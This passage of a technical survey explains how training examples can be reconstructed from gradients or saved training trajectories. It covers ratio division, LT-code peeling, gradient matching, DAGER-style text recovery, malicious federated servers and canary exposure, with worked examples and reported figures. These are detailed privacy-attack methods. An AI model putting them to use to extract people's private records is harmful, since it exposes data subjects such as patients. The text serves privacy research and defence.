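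For plain gradient descent, the adversary doesn't need the learning rate. If the neuron had weights $(0.3, 0.4)$ and bias $0.1$, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ leaves $(0.2, 0.45)$ and $0.05$. The weights changed by $(-0.1, 0.05)$ and the bias by $-0.05$, and dividing the first by the second again gives $(2, -1)$. When the layer is the network's first, $x$ is the training example itself, pixel by pixel. After Adam's first step, the same division would give only $(1, -1)$, since every entry moved by about the same amount.

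Batches complicate this because the gradients of their examples add up. Suppose the batch also contains $(0, 3)$, with $\delta = 0.25$ at the same neuron. The summed row is $(1, 0.25)$, the summed bias entry is $0.75$, and the ratio is about $(1.33, 0.33)$, which is two thirds of the first example plus one third of the second. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, derive the general rule that the ratio is always a combination of the inputs with weights that sum to one, though some of the weights can be negative. With $\delta = -0.25$ for the second example, the ratio would be $(4, -5)$, which resembles neither input.

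The examples don't blend if a neuron responds to only one of them. Many networks pass $z$ through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An example that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. A neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ and bias $-1$ has $z = 1$ for $(2, -1)$ and $z = -1$ for $(0, 3)$, so only the first example contributes to the gradient, and the division returns it exactly.

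### Peeling a batch apart

Geometry limits how many examples neurons can single out. The inputs that activate a neuron lie on one side of a flat boundary, so to single out an example, the boundary must separate it from all the others. That's impossible for an example surrounded by others. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that earlier attacks using one training round recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker chose the weights.

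Their own attack gets past the limit by subtraction. Having recovered $(2, -1)$ from the neuron that isolates it, the attacker can remove its share, $(1, -0.5)$ and $0.5$, from the blended neuron above. That leaves $(0, 0.75)$ and $0.25$, and their ratio is the second example, $(0, 3)$. The idea comes from Luby transform codes, which protect a message by sending many sums of randomly chosen pieces of it. A receiver finds a sum with only one unknown piece, solves for it, subtracts it from the other sums and looks again. In the attack, the neurons are the sums and the training examples are the pieces:

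1. Divide each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives one candidate example per neuron.
2. For each candidate, try every possible label. Run the example through a copy of the network and check whether it would have produced the observed bias gradient at the neurons that gave this candidate. A blend fails this test whatever the label.
3. Compute the gradients of the accepted examples and subtract them from the batch gradient.
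4. Start again with what remains, and stop when no new example passes.

The attacker can use the test in step 2 to identify the correct reconstructions without the original data. The attacker also gets the label from this test, which is needed for step 3.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that a passive observer recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 photographs. Their results on other datasets are more mixed, and all of them fall steeply by 256:

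| Share of the batch recovered by a passive observer | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| HARUS (phone sensor readings) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

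In one run with 256 examples, the attack removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive passes, then stalled with 195 left. It removed atypical examples first, such as unusually dark photographs, because they activate neurons that rarely respond to anything else. The risk therefore varies between examples, which an average recovery rate doesn't show. In a batch of medical records, patients with unusual records would probably be the most exposed.

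These figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. The network had two layers, the first of them fully connected with 1,000 ReLU neurons, and the arithmetic used 64 bits. The passive tests also used random weights, so their results apply to the start of a training run. This doesn't hinder an adversary with the full trajectory, who always has the first step, but the tests provide little evidence about much later steps.

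### Attackers who choose the weights

A malicious server in federated learning can send out weights that make examples easier to separate. By adjusting only the biases, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300. Two other attacks from 2026 also require the server to choose the weights, and their results don't show what a passive observer could do.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tables of numbers, where an attacker can't judge a reconstruction by looking at it because a wrong income record looks as plausible as a right one. The server gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, which divides the space of inputs into parallel slabs. An algebraic test certifies when a slab contains exactly one record, and the server then solves for that record and the value the model should predict for it. If a slab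 contains more than one record, the server divides it again in the next round. The attack takes several rounds, so it is not really a single-step attack. It also requires the client to compute each gradient on its full dataset and use whatever weights it receives.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, address networks whose first layer isn't fully connected, which includes most image models. These models start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, and have a fully connected layer only later. Division at that layer recovers its input, a vector of internal activations. Gong and colleagues then reconstruct the picture from the activations by searching for the sparsest picture consistent with them, meaning the one with the fewest nonzero numbers in a suitable encoding. Photographs, sound and text embeddings often have such encodings. The server in this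 attack alters the weights but not the architecture, so a client who checks only the architecture wouldn't detect it.

### Gradient matching

An older method works on almost any network and needs no control over it. The attacker searches for examples that would have produced the observed gradient:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; d\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x', y'),\; g_t\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. The search starts with random pixels and a random label. The attacker computes the gradient that the model at $\theta_t$ would give for them and compares it with the real one. Because the distance varies smoothly with the pixels, the attacker can calculate which way to nudge each pixel to reduce it. Then the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. It's ordinary training turned round, with the weights fixed and the image changing. For a batch, the attacker adjusts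 all the images together.

Bouros and Liavas trace the method to Zhu and colleagues, who in 2019 used the Euclidean distance between the two gradients. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues switched to cosine distance, which compares the gradients' directions and ignores their lengths. They also penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, since most of a natural photograph is smooth. Later attacks used more outside knowledge, such as a generative model trained on similar images.

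Larger batches make the search much harder. Bouros and Liavas tested Geiping's method on a three-layer fully connected network already trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. The LPIPS score, where lower is better, rose from 0.21 for batches of 16 to 0.48 for 64 and 0.60 for 256. They then combined matching with the ratios from the previous sections. Each ratio is a blend of several inputs, but sufficiently many ratios are enough to determine the flat space that contains all the inputs. For 16 CIFAR-10 images, a search confined to that space has 240 unknowns instead of 49,152. A version that pulled the images towards the space without confining them to it cut the score for batches of 64 from 0.48 to 0.21, but no method they tried scored below 0.57 for batches of 256.

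Surprisingly, that version's score improved from 0.16 to 0.03 when the attacker assumed a batch of 32 images instead of the true 16, because the extra slots absorbed duplicates that would otherwise have displaced real images. However, the score counts only the best 16 of the 32 reconstructions, so it applies only if the attacker can identify and discard the bad ones. Each score is an average over only five batches.

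The same work shows that the choice of activation function can matter. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks with ReLU had ten or fewer active neurons in the second layer, too few to estimate the flat space there, and the new method did badly on batches of 32 or more. Switching to LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, improved its score for batches of 128 from 0.66 to 0.09 (lower is better).

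Reconstructions are still noisy for deep networks and large photographs. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) clean them up with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. They train it on the attack's noisy reconstructions of similar public images. This raised perceptual similarity to the originals by up to 46%. The reconstructions improve on average, but some of the detail in a cleaned-up face may come from the public images, and Carletti and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a match with the private data.

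Some attacks train a network to turn gradients directly into inputs instead of searching for the inputs, as in *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025). The attacker in that paper lacks the model's weights and has to inject data into a client to collect pairs of inputs and gradients. Someone with the full trajectory could compute any number of these pairs without a client.

### When one gradient is enough in principle

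When gradient matching fails, either the gradient lacks the information needed to recover the examples or the search got stuck. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations helps a little in telling which. A batch of $B$ examples with $d$ numbers each, plus labels, has $B(d+1)$ unknowns, and the gradient gives one equation per weight. For 128 CIFAR-10 images, that's 393,344 unknowns, fewer than the 1.6 million equations from a first layer of 512 neurons. But having enough equations doesn't ensure a unique solution or a practical way to find it.

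Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, proved that one gradient at random weights can be enough. They consider a network $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$ with $m$ hidden neurons, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Apart from a constant factor, the derivative of the squared error with respect to $a_j$ is

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i),$$

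where $r_i$ is the model's error on example $i$. Every neuron thus measures the same unknown function of $w$ at its own known, random $w_j$. With enough neurons, the attacker can estimate properties of that function by averaging. Multiplying each $g_j$ by a suitable cubic polynomial in $w_j$ and taking the average gives approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} c_i\; x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i,$$

a three-dimensional array of numbers with one term per example, where the $c_i$ are constants. If the examples are linearly independent, the array splits into such terms in only one way, and the terms are the examples up to scaling. The third dimension is essential, because many different sets of vectors would add up to the same two-dimensional array.

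Besides independence, the efficient version of the attack requires a batch no larger than about $d^{1/4}$, which is around 7 for a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of neurons, $m$, must grow at least in proportion to $d$, and the reconstruction error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/m}$. The activation function can't be linear or quadratic. A linear network's gradient contains only one weighted sum of all the examples, so no algorithm could separate them.

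The theorem also assumes special weights. Every $a_j$ equals $1/m$, and in deeper networks Wang and colleagues set the early layers to pass the input along intact, which no ordinary run would do. So the theorem doesn't guarantee success against a typical trajectory, but it undercuts the view, common at the time, that a gradient is never enough without prior knowledge of the data. Wang and colleagues think attacks more likely fail because of poor search algorithms.

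The theorem also shows that recovering examples from a training step does not depend on memorisation. A model with random weights has learned nothing, yet its first gradient can contain the whole batch, because the training program computes that gradient from the batch. Later in the run, an example still affects the steps that use it, even if the finished model has completely forgotten it. Training for a single epoch or stopping early may well keep a model from memorising its data, but neither removes those steps from the trajectory.

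### Text

Gradient matching works better on images than on text because it relies on small adjustments, which are possible for pixels but not for words. But a vocabulary is finite, so an attacker can test each word in turn. DAGER (Petrov et al., 2024) does this for transformers, the networks behind most language models.

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of one, as a vector of length $d$. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, explain how DAGER exploits this. Stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens in the batch into a matrix $Z$. One part of the attention layer multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix, $Q = Z W_Q$, and the gradient for those weights is

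$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}.$$

Each column of this gradient is a combination of the token vectors. If $T < d$ and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has full rank $T$, the columns span the same space as the token vectors. The attacker computes that space and checks which words have vectors inside it. A word that wasn't in the batch is very unlikely to pass this check, because the space has only $T$ of the $d$ dimensions.

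This reveals the words, and deeper layers reveal their order. In a decoder, a model that predicts the next token, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker who has the start of a sentence can run the same check one layer up on each candidate for the next position. This word-by-word approach doesn't work on encoders, where the vector at every position depends on the whole sentence.

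The condition $T < d$ counts every token in the batch. With $d = 768$, eight sequences of 90 tokens satisfy it and nine do not. Once $T$ reaches $d$, the space can fill all the dimensions, in which case every word in the vocabulary passes. *SOMP* (2026) notes that DAGER is slow and becomes unstable even as $T$ approaches this limit. A pretraining step for a Pythia model uses about two million tokens, far more than any model's $d$, so the method does not work on such a step. It applies to fine-tuning on small batches.

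Kalikman and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail check with a gradual search that moves token vectors towards the space and then picks the nearest words. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, a decoder, the results were slightly better than DAGER's on unmodified gradients and degraded much less under mild added noise. The gain was larger on an encoder, where the attack scored about 60% on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, for batches of up to 16 sequences. The attacker in these tests knows the length of every sequence but doesn't use the gradient of the embedding layer, the table that assigns each token its vector. A full-trajectory adversary also has that gradient. Under plain gradient descent, its nonzero rows would shorten the search by identifying the batch's words, unless the model shares the table with its output layer. McMahan and colleagues pointed out this leak in 2016.

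Adam makes this harder too, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. This generally destroys the pattern that DAGER relies on, so an observer would want the optimiser's saved averages. But text can sometimes be recovered despite the loss of scale. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack by an adversarial server on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full model. The server targets a gradient that is a multiple of one token's vector. Adam's first step preserves little more than the signs of the entries, but for a long vector these are usually enough to pick the right token from the vocabulary. On RoBERTa-base, the attack recovered every token of 16-token texts with both Adam and plain gradient descent. For 32-token texts, it recovered 78% of tokens with Adam and 79% with plain gradient descent.

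### Rounding and unseen steps

A server in federated learning may receive the gradient directly. An observer who has only the weights saved after each step must subtract two nearly equal numbers, so the precision of the saved format limits the accuracy of the result. Suppose a step changes a weight of about 0.05 by 0.00001. In 32-bit format, the error in the difference is below 0.1%. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart, so the saved weight may not change at all. Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights to avoid losing such small changes, and that copy would be much more useful to an adversary.

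Peeling is probably among the attacks most sensitive to errors, because one wrong subtraction spoils every later recovery, whereas a search that minimises a distance can tolerate a mismatch.

A different problem arises when the attacker sees two iterates but not the several steps between them. If the first layer is trained by plain gradient descent, the ratio trick still partly works, because the total change is still a sum of inputs, each multiplied by some number. A neuron that only one example ever activated would still reveal that example exactly. But the subtraction that follows no longer works, because it requires gradients at weights the attacker never saw. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging, where this problem arises, to future work.

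## What does a sequence of steps reveal that one step does not?

An example that stays in the training data for 50 epochs contributes to about 50 steps, each computed at different weights and usually with the example batched with different examples. How much the extra steps help an observer depends heavily on how the training program groups examples into batches. A linear regression with three examples shows why and can be solved by hand.

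### Training on all the data at every step

The model has two weights, predicts $x \cdot \theta$ for an input $x$, and has no intercept (no constant term). Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}\|X\theta - y\|^2$, where each row of $X$ is one input and $y$ holds the labels:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If every step uses all three examples, the gradient is

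$$X^\top(X\theta - y) = A\theta - b, \qquad A = X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $\theta_0 = (0, 0)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the next three iterates are $(0.4, 0.7)$, $(0.65, 1.01)$ and $(0.819, 1.14)$. An observer who divides each move by 0.1 gets $b - A\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights before that move. The first move gives $b = (4, 7)$, because $\theta_0$ is zero. The second gives $(2.5, 3.1)$, so $A$ must map $(0.4, 0.7)$ to $(1.5, 3.9)$. The third gives $(1.69, 1.3)$, so $A$ must also map $(0.65, 1.01)$ to $(2.31, 5.7)$, and only one matrix satisfies both conditions.

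Three steps therefore reveal $A$ and $b$, which contain five distinct numbers because $A$ is symmetric. The finished model, $(13/9, 10/9)$, provides only two numbers, and infinitely many choices of $A$ and $b$ produce it. With $d$ features, $d+1$ steps are generally enough. The observer can then compute the rest of the run, so later steps add no information.

The observer still doesn't have the examples. The path depends on the data only through $A$ and $b$, and many datasets share both. Take any rotation $Q$ of three-dimensional space, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, and replace $X$ with $QX$ and $y$ with $Qy$. Each new example is a blend of the three old ones, but

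$$(QX)^\top (QX) = X^\top Q^\top Q X = X^\top X, \qquad (QX)^\top (Qy) = X^\top y.$$

One such rotation turns the data into three quite different examples:

| Original input | Original label | Rotated input | Rotated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1/3, 2) | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | (4/3, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | (1/3, 1) | 1 |

Both datasets produce the same iterates however long training lasts, so the trajectory doesn't reveal which one was used. It doesn't reveal the number of examples either, because the two examples $(1, 2)$ with label $11/3$ and $(1, -1)$ with label $1/3$ also give the same $A$ and $b$.

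Outside knowledge can greatly reduce this ambiguity. Suppose the observer knows that there are three examples and that they contain only non-negative whole numbers. The squares in the second column add up to 5, so that column must contain 0, 1 and 2. The squares in the first column add up to 2, so it must contain two ones and a zero. The off-diagonal entry of $A$ then allows only one pairing of the two columns, which gives the true inputs. Two sets of labels remain possible, $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(3, 3, 1)$ in the original order. If the training program also logged the loss, its value at $\theta_0$ would show which set is correct, since it is 7 for the first and 9.5 for the second.

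### Seeing the same example twice

The observer learns much more if each step uses a single example. The gradient from an example $(x, y)$ is $(x \cdot \theta - y)\,x$. For the third example at $\theta = (0, 0)$, that is $-3(1, 1)$. The input is therefore a multiple of $(1, 1)$, but its size is unknown, because $(1, 1)$ with label 3 and $(3, 3)$ with label 1 both give this gradient. Every candidate has the form $x = s(1, 1)$ and $y = 3/s$.

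Suppose the same example comes up again when the weights are $(0.4, 0.7)$. Its gradient is then $-1.9(1, 1)$. A candidate of size $s$ would give $(1.1s^2 - 3)(1, 1)$, which matches only if $s^2 = 1$. The second visit therefore determines the size, leaving two candidates: $(1, 1)$ with label 3 and $(-1, -1)$ with label $-3$. Further visits can't distinguish them, because they give the same gradient at all weights, but knowing that the inputs are pixel values, which can't be negative, would rule out the second.

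The second visit helps only because the weights moved in a direction that changed the model's prediction for this example. If they had moved at right angles to $(1, 1)$, the gradient would not have changed. If the model had an intercept, the first visit would have been enough, because dividing the weight gradient by the intercept's gradient gives the input.

The observer also has to know that the two gradients came from the same example. Here that is fairly easy because they point along the same line, although a different example on that line could be mistaken for the first. In a neural network, an example's gradient changes direction as the weights change, so it is harder to tell which gradients came from the same example without the batch lists.

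### Changing batches and new arrivals

Most training falls between these extremes, with batches that hold several examples and change from one epoch to the next. Those changes can remove the rotation ambiguity completely. Suppose each step of the regression uses two of the three examples, and the observer knows which two. After three visits to a pair, at weights that don't all lie on one line, the observer can solve for that pair's own $A$ and $b$. Once this is done for all three pairs, add the matrices of the two pairs that contain the first example, subtract the matrix of the pair that doesn't, and halve the result:

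$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the first example's $xx^\top$, so its input is $(1, 0)$ up to sign. The same arithmetic on the vectors $b$ gives $(1, 0)$, so the label is 1. The other two examples follow in the same way. Nine steps on pairs are enough to recover all three examples up to sign, but even infinitely many steps on the full dataset recover none. A server can use similar subtraction to separate clients' updates in a federated sum if it knows which clients took part in each round.

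In regression this works exactly, even though the weights move between steps, because each example's gradient follows a simple formula that holds at all weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so an observer who subtracts one batch gradient from another has to assume that the weights barely changed between the two, which is more plausible with a low learning rate. Separating the gradients of $N$ examples also takes at least $B$ epochs, where $B$ is the batch size, because each epoch yields only $N/B$ batch gradients. That is feasible for batches of 16, but not for a language model that reads its data once in batches of a thousand sequences.

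A person whose data arrives partway through the run is easier to isolate. Suppose the regression trains on its first two examples for three steps, which lets an observer solve for their $A$ and $b$, and the third example then joins. The next step's gradient is $(-2.674, -2.809)$. The observer can subtract the first two examples' contribution, $(-0.729, -0.864)$, which leaves $-1.945(1, 1)$ for the third. The same subtraction one step later leaves $-1.397(1, 1)$, and these two remainders determine the third example up to sign. The first two examples remain ambiguous, so in this run the observer can recover only the data of the person who joined late.

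An adversary can sometimes do this without the iterates. Wen and colleagues describe an attack called Updates-Leak, in which the adversary can only query a model before and after an update. The adversary trains many other models, updates each with known samples, and learns how a change in a model's outputs relates to the samples that caused it. They then apply this to the change in the real model's outputs. Noticing when data enters can therefore help even someone with two snapshots and no access to the weights, although the iterates on either side of the update would contain far more information.

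### Why enough equations may not be enough

The three examples contain nine unknown numbers. Five full-batch steps provide ten equations, two per step, but only five of these are independent, so five steps are not enough to determine the examples.

The same caution applies to larger models. Wang and colleagues point out that gradient inversion is NP-complete in general, even for a single example. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, so a unique solution might exist but take too long to find. This is a worst-case result, and many particular networks are easy to invert.

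Experiments on finished models show that images can closely reproduce the final weights even when they are not the training images. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers on photographs from CIFAR-10, then searched for images that would lead training to the same final weights. A search that started from random noise ended in noise, and one that started from photographs the classifier had never seen returned them almost unchanged. Both results reproduced the weights closely. For the larger network, which had nearly 19 million weights, the noise came closest, with a squared distance from the true weights of 0.00006, compared with 0.0017 for a search that started from the real training images and 0.0064 for the unseen photographs.

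Someone with the trajectory could reject many of these incorrect datasets by checking whether they also reproduce the intermediate weights. In linear regression, however, a rotated dataset would pass every such check.

Nonlinearity can help here. The matrix $A$ contains sums of products of two input values. Rotations preserve these sums, but not sums of products of three values. For instance, the cubes of the first input value add up to 2 in the original data and about 2.44 in the rotated data. Many nonlinear models have gradients that depend on such three-way sums, which a linear model's gradient never does. The tensor method of Wang and colleagues uses these three-way products to separate the examples in a batch.

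A ReLU makes the effect easy to see. Suppose the regression instead predicts $x \cdot \theta$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. At $\theta = (1, -0.5)$, only the third original example contributes to the gradient, which is $(-2.5, -2.5)$. In the rotated dataset, only the example $(4/3, 0)$ contributes, and the gradient is about $(-0.89, 0)$. As the weights move, the ReLU changes which examples contribute, which helps the observer in much the same way as changing the batches.

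But the trajectory can distinguish the two datasets only if it passes through weights where the switching happens. If this ReLU model started at $(0.4, 0.7)$, every example in both datasets would stay switched on for the whole run, and the two paths would be identical, just as in the linear model. In a network with thousands of neurons, each switching at different inputs, two different datasets are much less likely to produce identical paths. This is a reason to expect the network's trajectory to identify the examples, but it isn't proof.

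### Noise and late steps

Rounding errors or deliberately added noise can hide an example's contribution to a single step. If the noise is independent from step to step, an observer can reduce it by averaging. The average of the gradients observed over 100 visits to an example at the same weights has a tenth of the noise of a single gradient. The privacy accounting for DP-SGD therefore has to count the privacy loss from every step, including repeated visits to the same data.

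The other examples in a random batch act like noise too. An observer who knows which examples were in each batch can average the steps that include the target and subtract the average of the steps that don't. The difference is roughly the target's contribution, provided the weights didn't change much over those steps.

Both kinds of averaging help less in real training, because the gradient usually shrinks as the model learns. Suppose the model's error on one example halves between visits while the noise stays the same size. The evidence from a visit grows with the square of the error, so successive visits contribute $1, \frac{1}{4}, \frac{1}{16}, \ldots$ in relative terms, which adds up to $\frac{4}{3}$. Even with unlimited visits, the best weighted average is only about 13% less noisy than the first visit alone.

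Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) measured this decline in *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization*. Between the first epoch and the hundredth, the length of the gradient fell about a hundredfold in LeNet, a small image classifier, and about thirtyfold in ResNet18, a deeper one. They also ran a single-gradient attack on a third network, AlexNet, and measured the quality of the reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared pixel error. The PSNR was 18 dB on the untrained network, 14 dB after 20 epochs and 8 dB after 40.

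Some work on defences assumes that the end of training is safe. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) defines a safety condition that excludes any weights at which the gradient is tiny for every input, on the grounds that an attack there is nearly impossible. That is reasonable when noise or rounding error is much larger than the gradient. Otherwise, a small gradient can still be informative. In exact arithmetic, $-0.0001(1, 1)$ reveals the direction of the input as well as $-3(1, 1)$ does. The attack that Li, Gu and colleagues tested compares gradients by Euclidean distance, which becomes less useful as both gradients shrink. Comparing their directions would avoid this problem.

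Late steps shrink towards zero when the model fits every input almost perfectly, but a zero full-batch gradient doesn't guarantee such a fit. At the regression's final weights, the three examples' gradients sum to zero, but the model's errors on them are $4/9$, $2/9$ and $-4/9$. If training continued with one example per step, the weights would keep moving, and each move would lie along one example's input. When a model can't fit every example, late steps stay informative about the examples it fits worst, such as mislabelled records or unusual patients.

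### Experiments that combine several steps

Few experiments have tested whether repeated visits to the same data improve reconstruction. Most attacks use one gradient, and some theorists deliberately consider only that case. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that a server can't obtain a second gradient from exactly the same batch, because the client chooses the batch.

Li, Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test. Earlier attempts had combined at most four gradients, on small batches and simple models. Theirs uses ten, which a federated server collects from one client as the model changes. They motivate it partly by counting: one gradient of a small LeNet has about 50,000 entries, far fewer than the unknowns in a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images. Ten gradients have about 500,000 entries between them, which is at least enough to make recovery conceivable. The attack works as follows:

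1. Use the last layer's gradients to work out the labels in each batch. For batches of 32 images from 100 classes, this was right 99.7% of the time.
2. Pick out ten gradients that appear to come from the same batch, because their labels match and they point in similar directions.
3. Run a separate gradient-matching search for each of the ten, all from the same starting images.
4. Combine the ten results into one set of images, for example by taking the median of each pixel, so that searches that went badly wrong have little influence. Start the ten searches again from there, and repeat.

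The method tolerates mistakes in the second step as long as fewer than half of the ten gradients are bad. The main theorem assumes that each good search has a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. This is rarely true of neural networks, but Li, Gu and colleagues also extend the theorem to losses with other shapes.

They report better reconstructions than five single-gradient attacks, for batches of up to 128 images and networks as large as ResNet18. The extra information may not explain the whole improvement, because ten linked searches are also less likely to get stuck than one. Searching from ten different starting points with a single gradient might provide part of that benefit.

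The attack also needs the same batch to recur, which happens if a client uses all its data in every round or keeps its batches fixed. If the data is shuffled every epoch, an example is batched with different examples each time, so the attack's second step would have few gradients to group together. The regression suggests that reshuffling should help an observer who has the batch lists, but this attack isn't designed to exploit it.

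In some federated recommendation systems, each user's embedding, a vector that represents their tastes, never leaves the device. The server then lacks part of the model as well as the data, so too many possible reconstructions fit a single gradient. *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the reconstruction error by matching gradients from several training steps at once. The attack was most effective early in training and weakened as the model converged. It still worked when the gradients were as many as 230 steps apart, so the server doesn't need to see consecutive steps.

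There is more evidence on inferring facts about a batch than on reconstructing its contents. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, gave an adversary the gradients of one fixed batch, recomputed after each epoch as the model trained. The adversary had to infer something that everyone in the batch shared, such as their gender. For each round $i$, the adversary trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability of each answer $a$ from that round's gradient $g_i$, and then combined the estimates over $R$ rounds:

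$$\log P(a \mid g_1, \ldots, g_R) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{R} \log P(a \mid g_i) - (R-1)\log P(a) + \text{constant}.$$

The subtraction keeps the adversary from counting their prior belief $R$ times. The formula treats the rounds as independent once the answer is known, which can't be quite right when every gradient comes from the same records.

On most of the five datasets, combining rounds worked better than the best single round. When the adversary inferred gender from census records in batches of 16, the combined attack correctly identified 98% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. On medical records it identified only 16%, probably because the dataset lists many patients' gender as unknown.

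More rounds didn't always help. When the adversary had only 100 records for training the classifiers, ten rounds were no better than five. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues think this is probably because late gradients are small and vary little, so a classifier needs more data to learn from them, and the errors of poorly trained classifiers add up in the sum. An adversary could ignore the later rounds, so this weakness in the attack doesn't mean that the extra gradients protect anyone.

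The clearest figures for a gain from several gradients come from robots, but they don't measure repeated visits at all. Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a robot that moves around indoor scenes and sends a server one gradient for each camera frame. All the gradients in a sequence come from the same weights, and each frame appears once. What links them is that neighbouring frames show nearly the same view. Bhujel and colleagues trained a network on similar sequences to reconstruct each frame from its own gradient, the earlier gradients and the frames already reconstructed:

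| Gradients in the sequence | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.85 dB | 0.781 |
| 8 | 18.74 dB | 0.375 |
| 16 | 18.57 dB | 0.395 |
| 32 | 19.62 dB | 0.377 |
| 64 | 20.29 dB | 0.375 |

Going from one gradient to eight cut the squared pixel error by about three quarters. Longer sequences improved the pixel score slightly more but did not change perceptual quality. The comparison with one gradient somewhat overstates the gain, because the network does poorly without a sequence. An existing attack that treats every frame separately reached 16.79 dB in the same setting, so the gain over the best single-gradient attack was about 2 dB rather than 6 dB.

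The robot's server, like some other federated servers, receives separate gradients, so it has more information than the iterates alone. The correlation between frames is also specific to data that arrives in order, such as video, speech or a patient's successive readings. If a training program shuffles such data first, an attack of this kind would have to work out the original order before it could use the correlation.

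## How much more does an observer of training recover than someone with the finished model?

An observer of training can always recover at least as much of the data as someone who has only the finished model. In experiments, the observer's advantage has ranged from almost none to substantial.

### Prompting earlier versions of a model

Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*. They fine-tuned language models by federated averaging among 100 clients, choosing 20 at random for each of 700 rounds. Between one and ten clients were victims, whose data contained 200 canaries, which are artificial records planted in training data to measure leakage. Each canary was a sentence with an invented phone number, credit-card number, email address or postal address. The attacker was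 another client, who knew how each sentence began. The attacker gave a model that opening, took its three most likely continuations, and succeeded if one of them contained the exact secret.

To follow the canaries through training, Rashid and colleagues used a measure called exposure. It ranks a canary against random alternatives in the same format, such as other phone numbers in the same sentence, by how probable the model makes each one:

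$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank},$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible alternatives. Exposure rises by one whenever the rank halves, so a canary that moves from 64th place to 4th gains 4.

Exposure was higher in rounds when a victim took part and fell gradually in between, as training on other clients' data overwrote some of what the model had learned, an effect researchers call forgetting. In the run that Rashid and colleagues plot, no victim took part after round 650, and exposure kept falling until training ended at round 700. An attacker with only the final model can use only what it still retains, while an attacker who saved earlier models can use one from a round when a victim had just taken part.

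The advantage of having earlier models depends on how long the victim has been absent when training ends. Suppose a canary's extra exposure fades by 10% a round. A client who takes part in a fifth of the rounds has been absent for four rounds on average when training ends, which leaves 66% of the extra exposure. After 50 rounds, only 0.5% is left. But under random selection, a single victim would miss the last 50 rounds in only about one run in 70,000 ($0.8^{50}$). If the other results come from runs like the plotted one, the final model leaked less than it normally would, and the comparison exaggerates the value of earlier models.

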